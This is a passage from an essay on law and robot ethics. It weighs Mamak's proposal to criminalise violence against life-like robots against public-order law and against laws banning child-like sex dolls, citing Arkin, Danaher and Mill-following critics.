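The better reason to be stricter about the real attack is that it can frighten bystanders. People watching the film know that the men on the screen cannot hurt them, while a man swinging a bat at a robot a few metres away might turn on someone nearby. This justifies treating the two cases differently, but it has little to do with robots, since a man who swings a bat at a letter box is just as frightening. Laws against threatening behaviour can deal with both. A weaker reason is that physical robots may draw more empathy than virtual ones, as Seo and colleagues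 found, but that evidence is too thin to support a criminal offence.

Mamak's proposal therefore adds less than it first seems to. It would mainly apply to owners who beat life-like robots in public for no artistic or practical purpose, but who don't frighten anyone enough to break existing public-order law. Such people exist, but there are no good figures on how many, and the case for a new offence would be stronger if they were common.

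### Laws against child-like sex dolls

Some legislatures already regulate a physical object more strictly than some fictional depictions. In 2019 Australia made it a crime to possess a sex doll that resembles a child, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, and Florida also banned possession that year. By contrast, in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child, although legislators may still restrict obscene material. England, however, bans possession of some sexual drawings of children.

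Supporters of these laws argue that the dolls encourage their users to abuse children, make such abuse seem normal and could help abusers to groom victims. They also fear that manufacturers could model a doll on a real child. All but the last of these reasons depend on how the dolls affect behaviour, and evidence about that is scarce. In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that child-like robots might instead help to treat people who are sexually attracted to children, much as methadone helps people addicted to heroin.

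Danaher offered a justification that does not depend on such effects. In a 2017 article on robots made for simulated rape or child abuse, he argued that the criminal law may sometimes forbid serious moral wrongs that cause no further harm. He thought that using such a robot is wrong because it shows either a disturbing character or a disturbing indifference to what the act means to other people. He made this argument tentatively, to start a debate. Critics who follow Mill reject the principle because a majority could use it to punish any private conduct it despised. People who share Arkin's hope that the robots could reduce abuse add that a ban would prevent researchers from finding out. Danaher replied in 2019 that researchers probably could not test this properly, and that there is a provisional case for restricting the robots.

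These laws show that legislators will sometimes ban an object that feels nothing, but they are a poor precedent for Mamak's proposal. They apply in private homes, where he would allow violence against robots, and they are meant to protect children rather than passers-by. They also ban dolls because of what the dolls represent and how people use them, so a ban on kicking any robot that looks alive would need a different justification.
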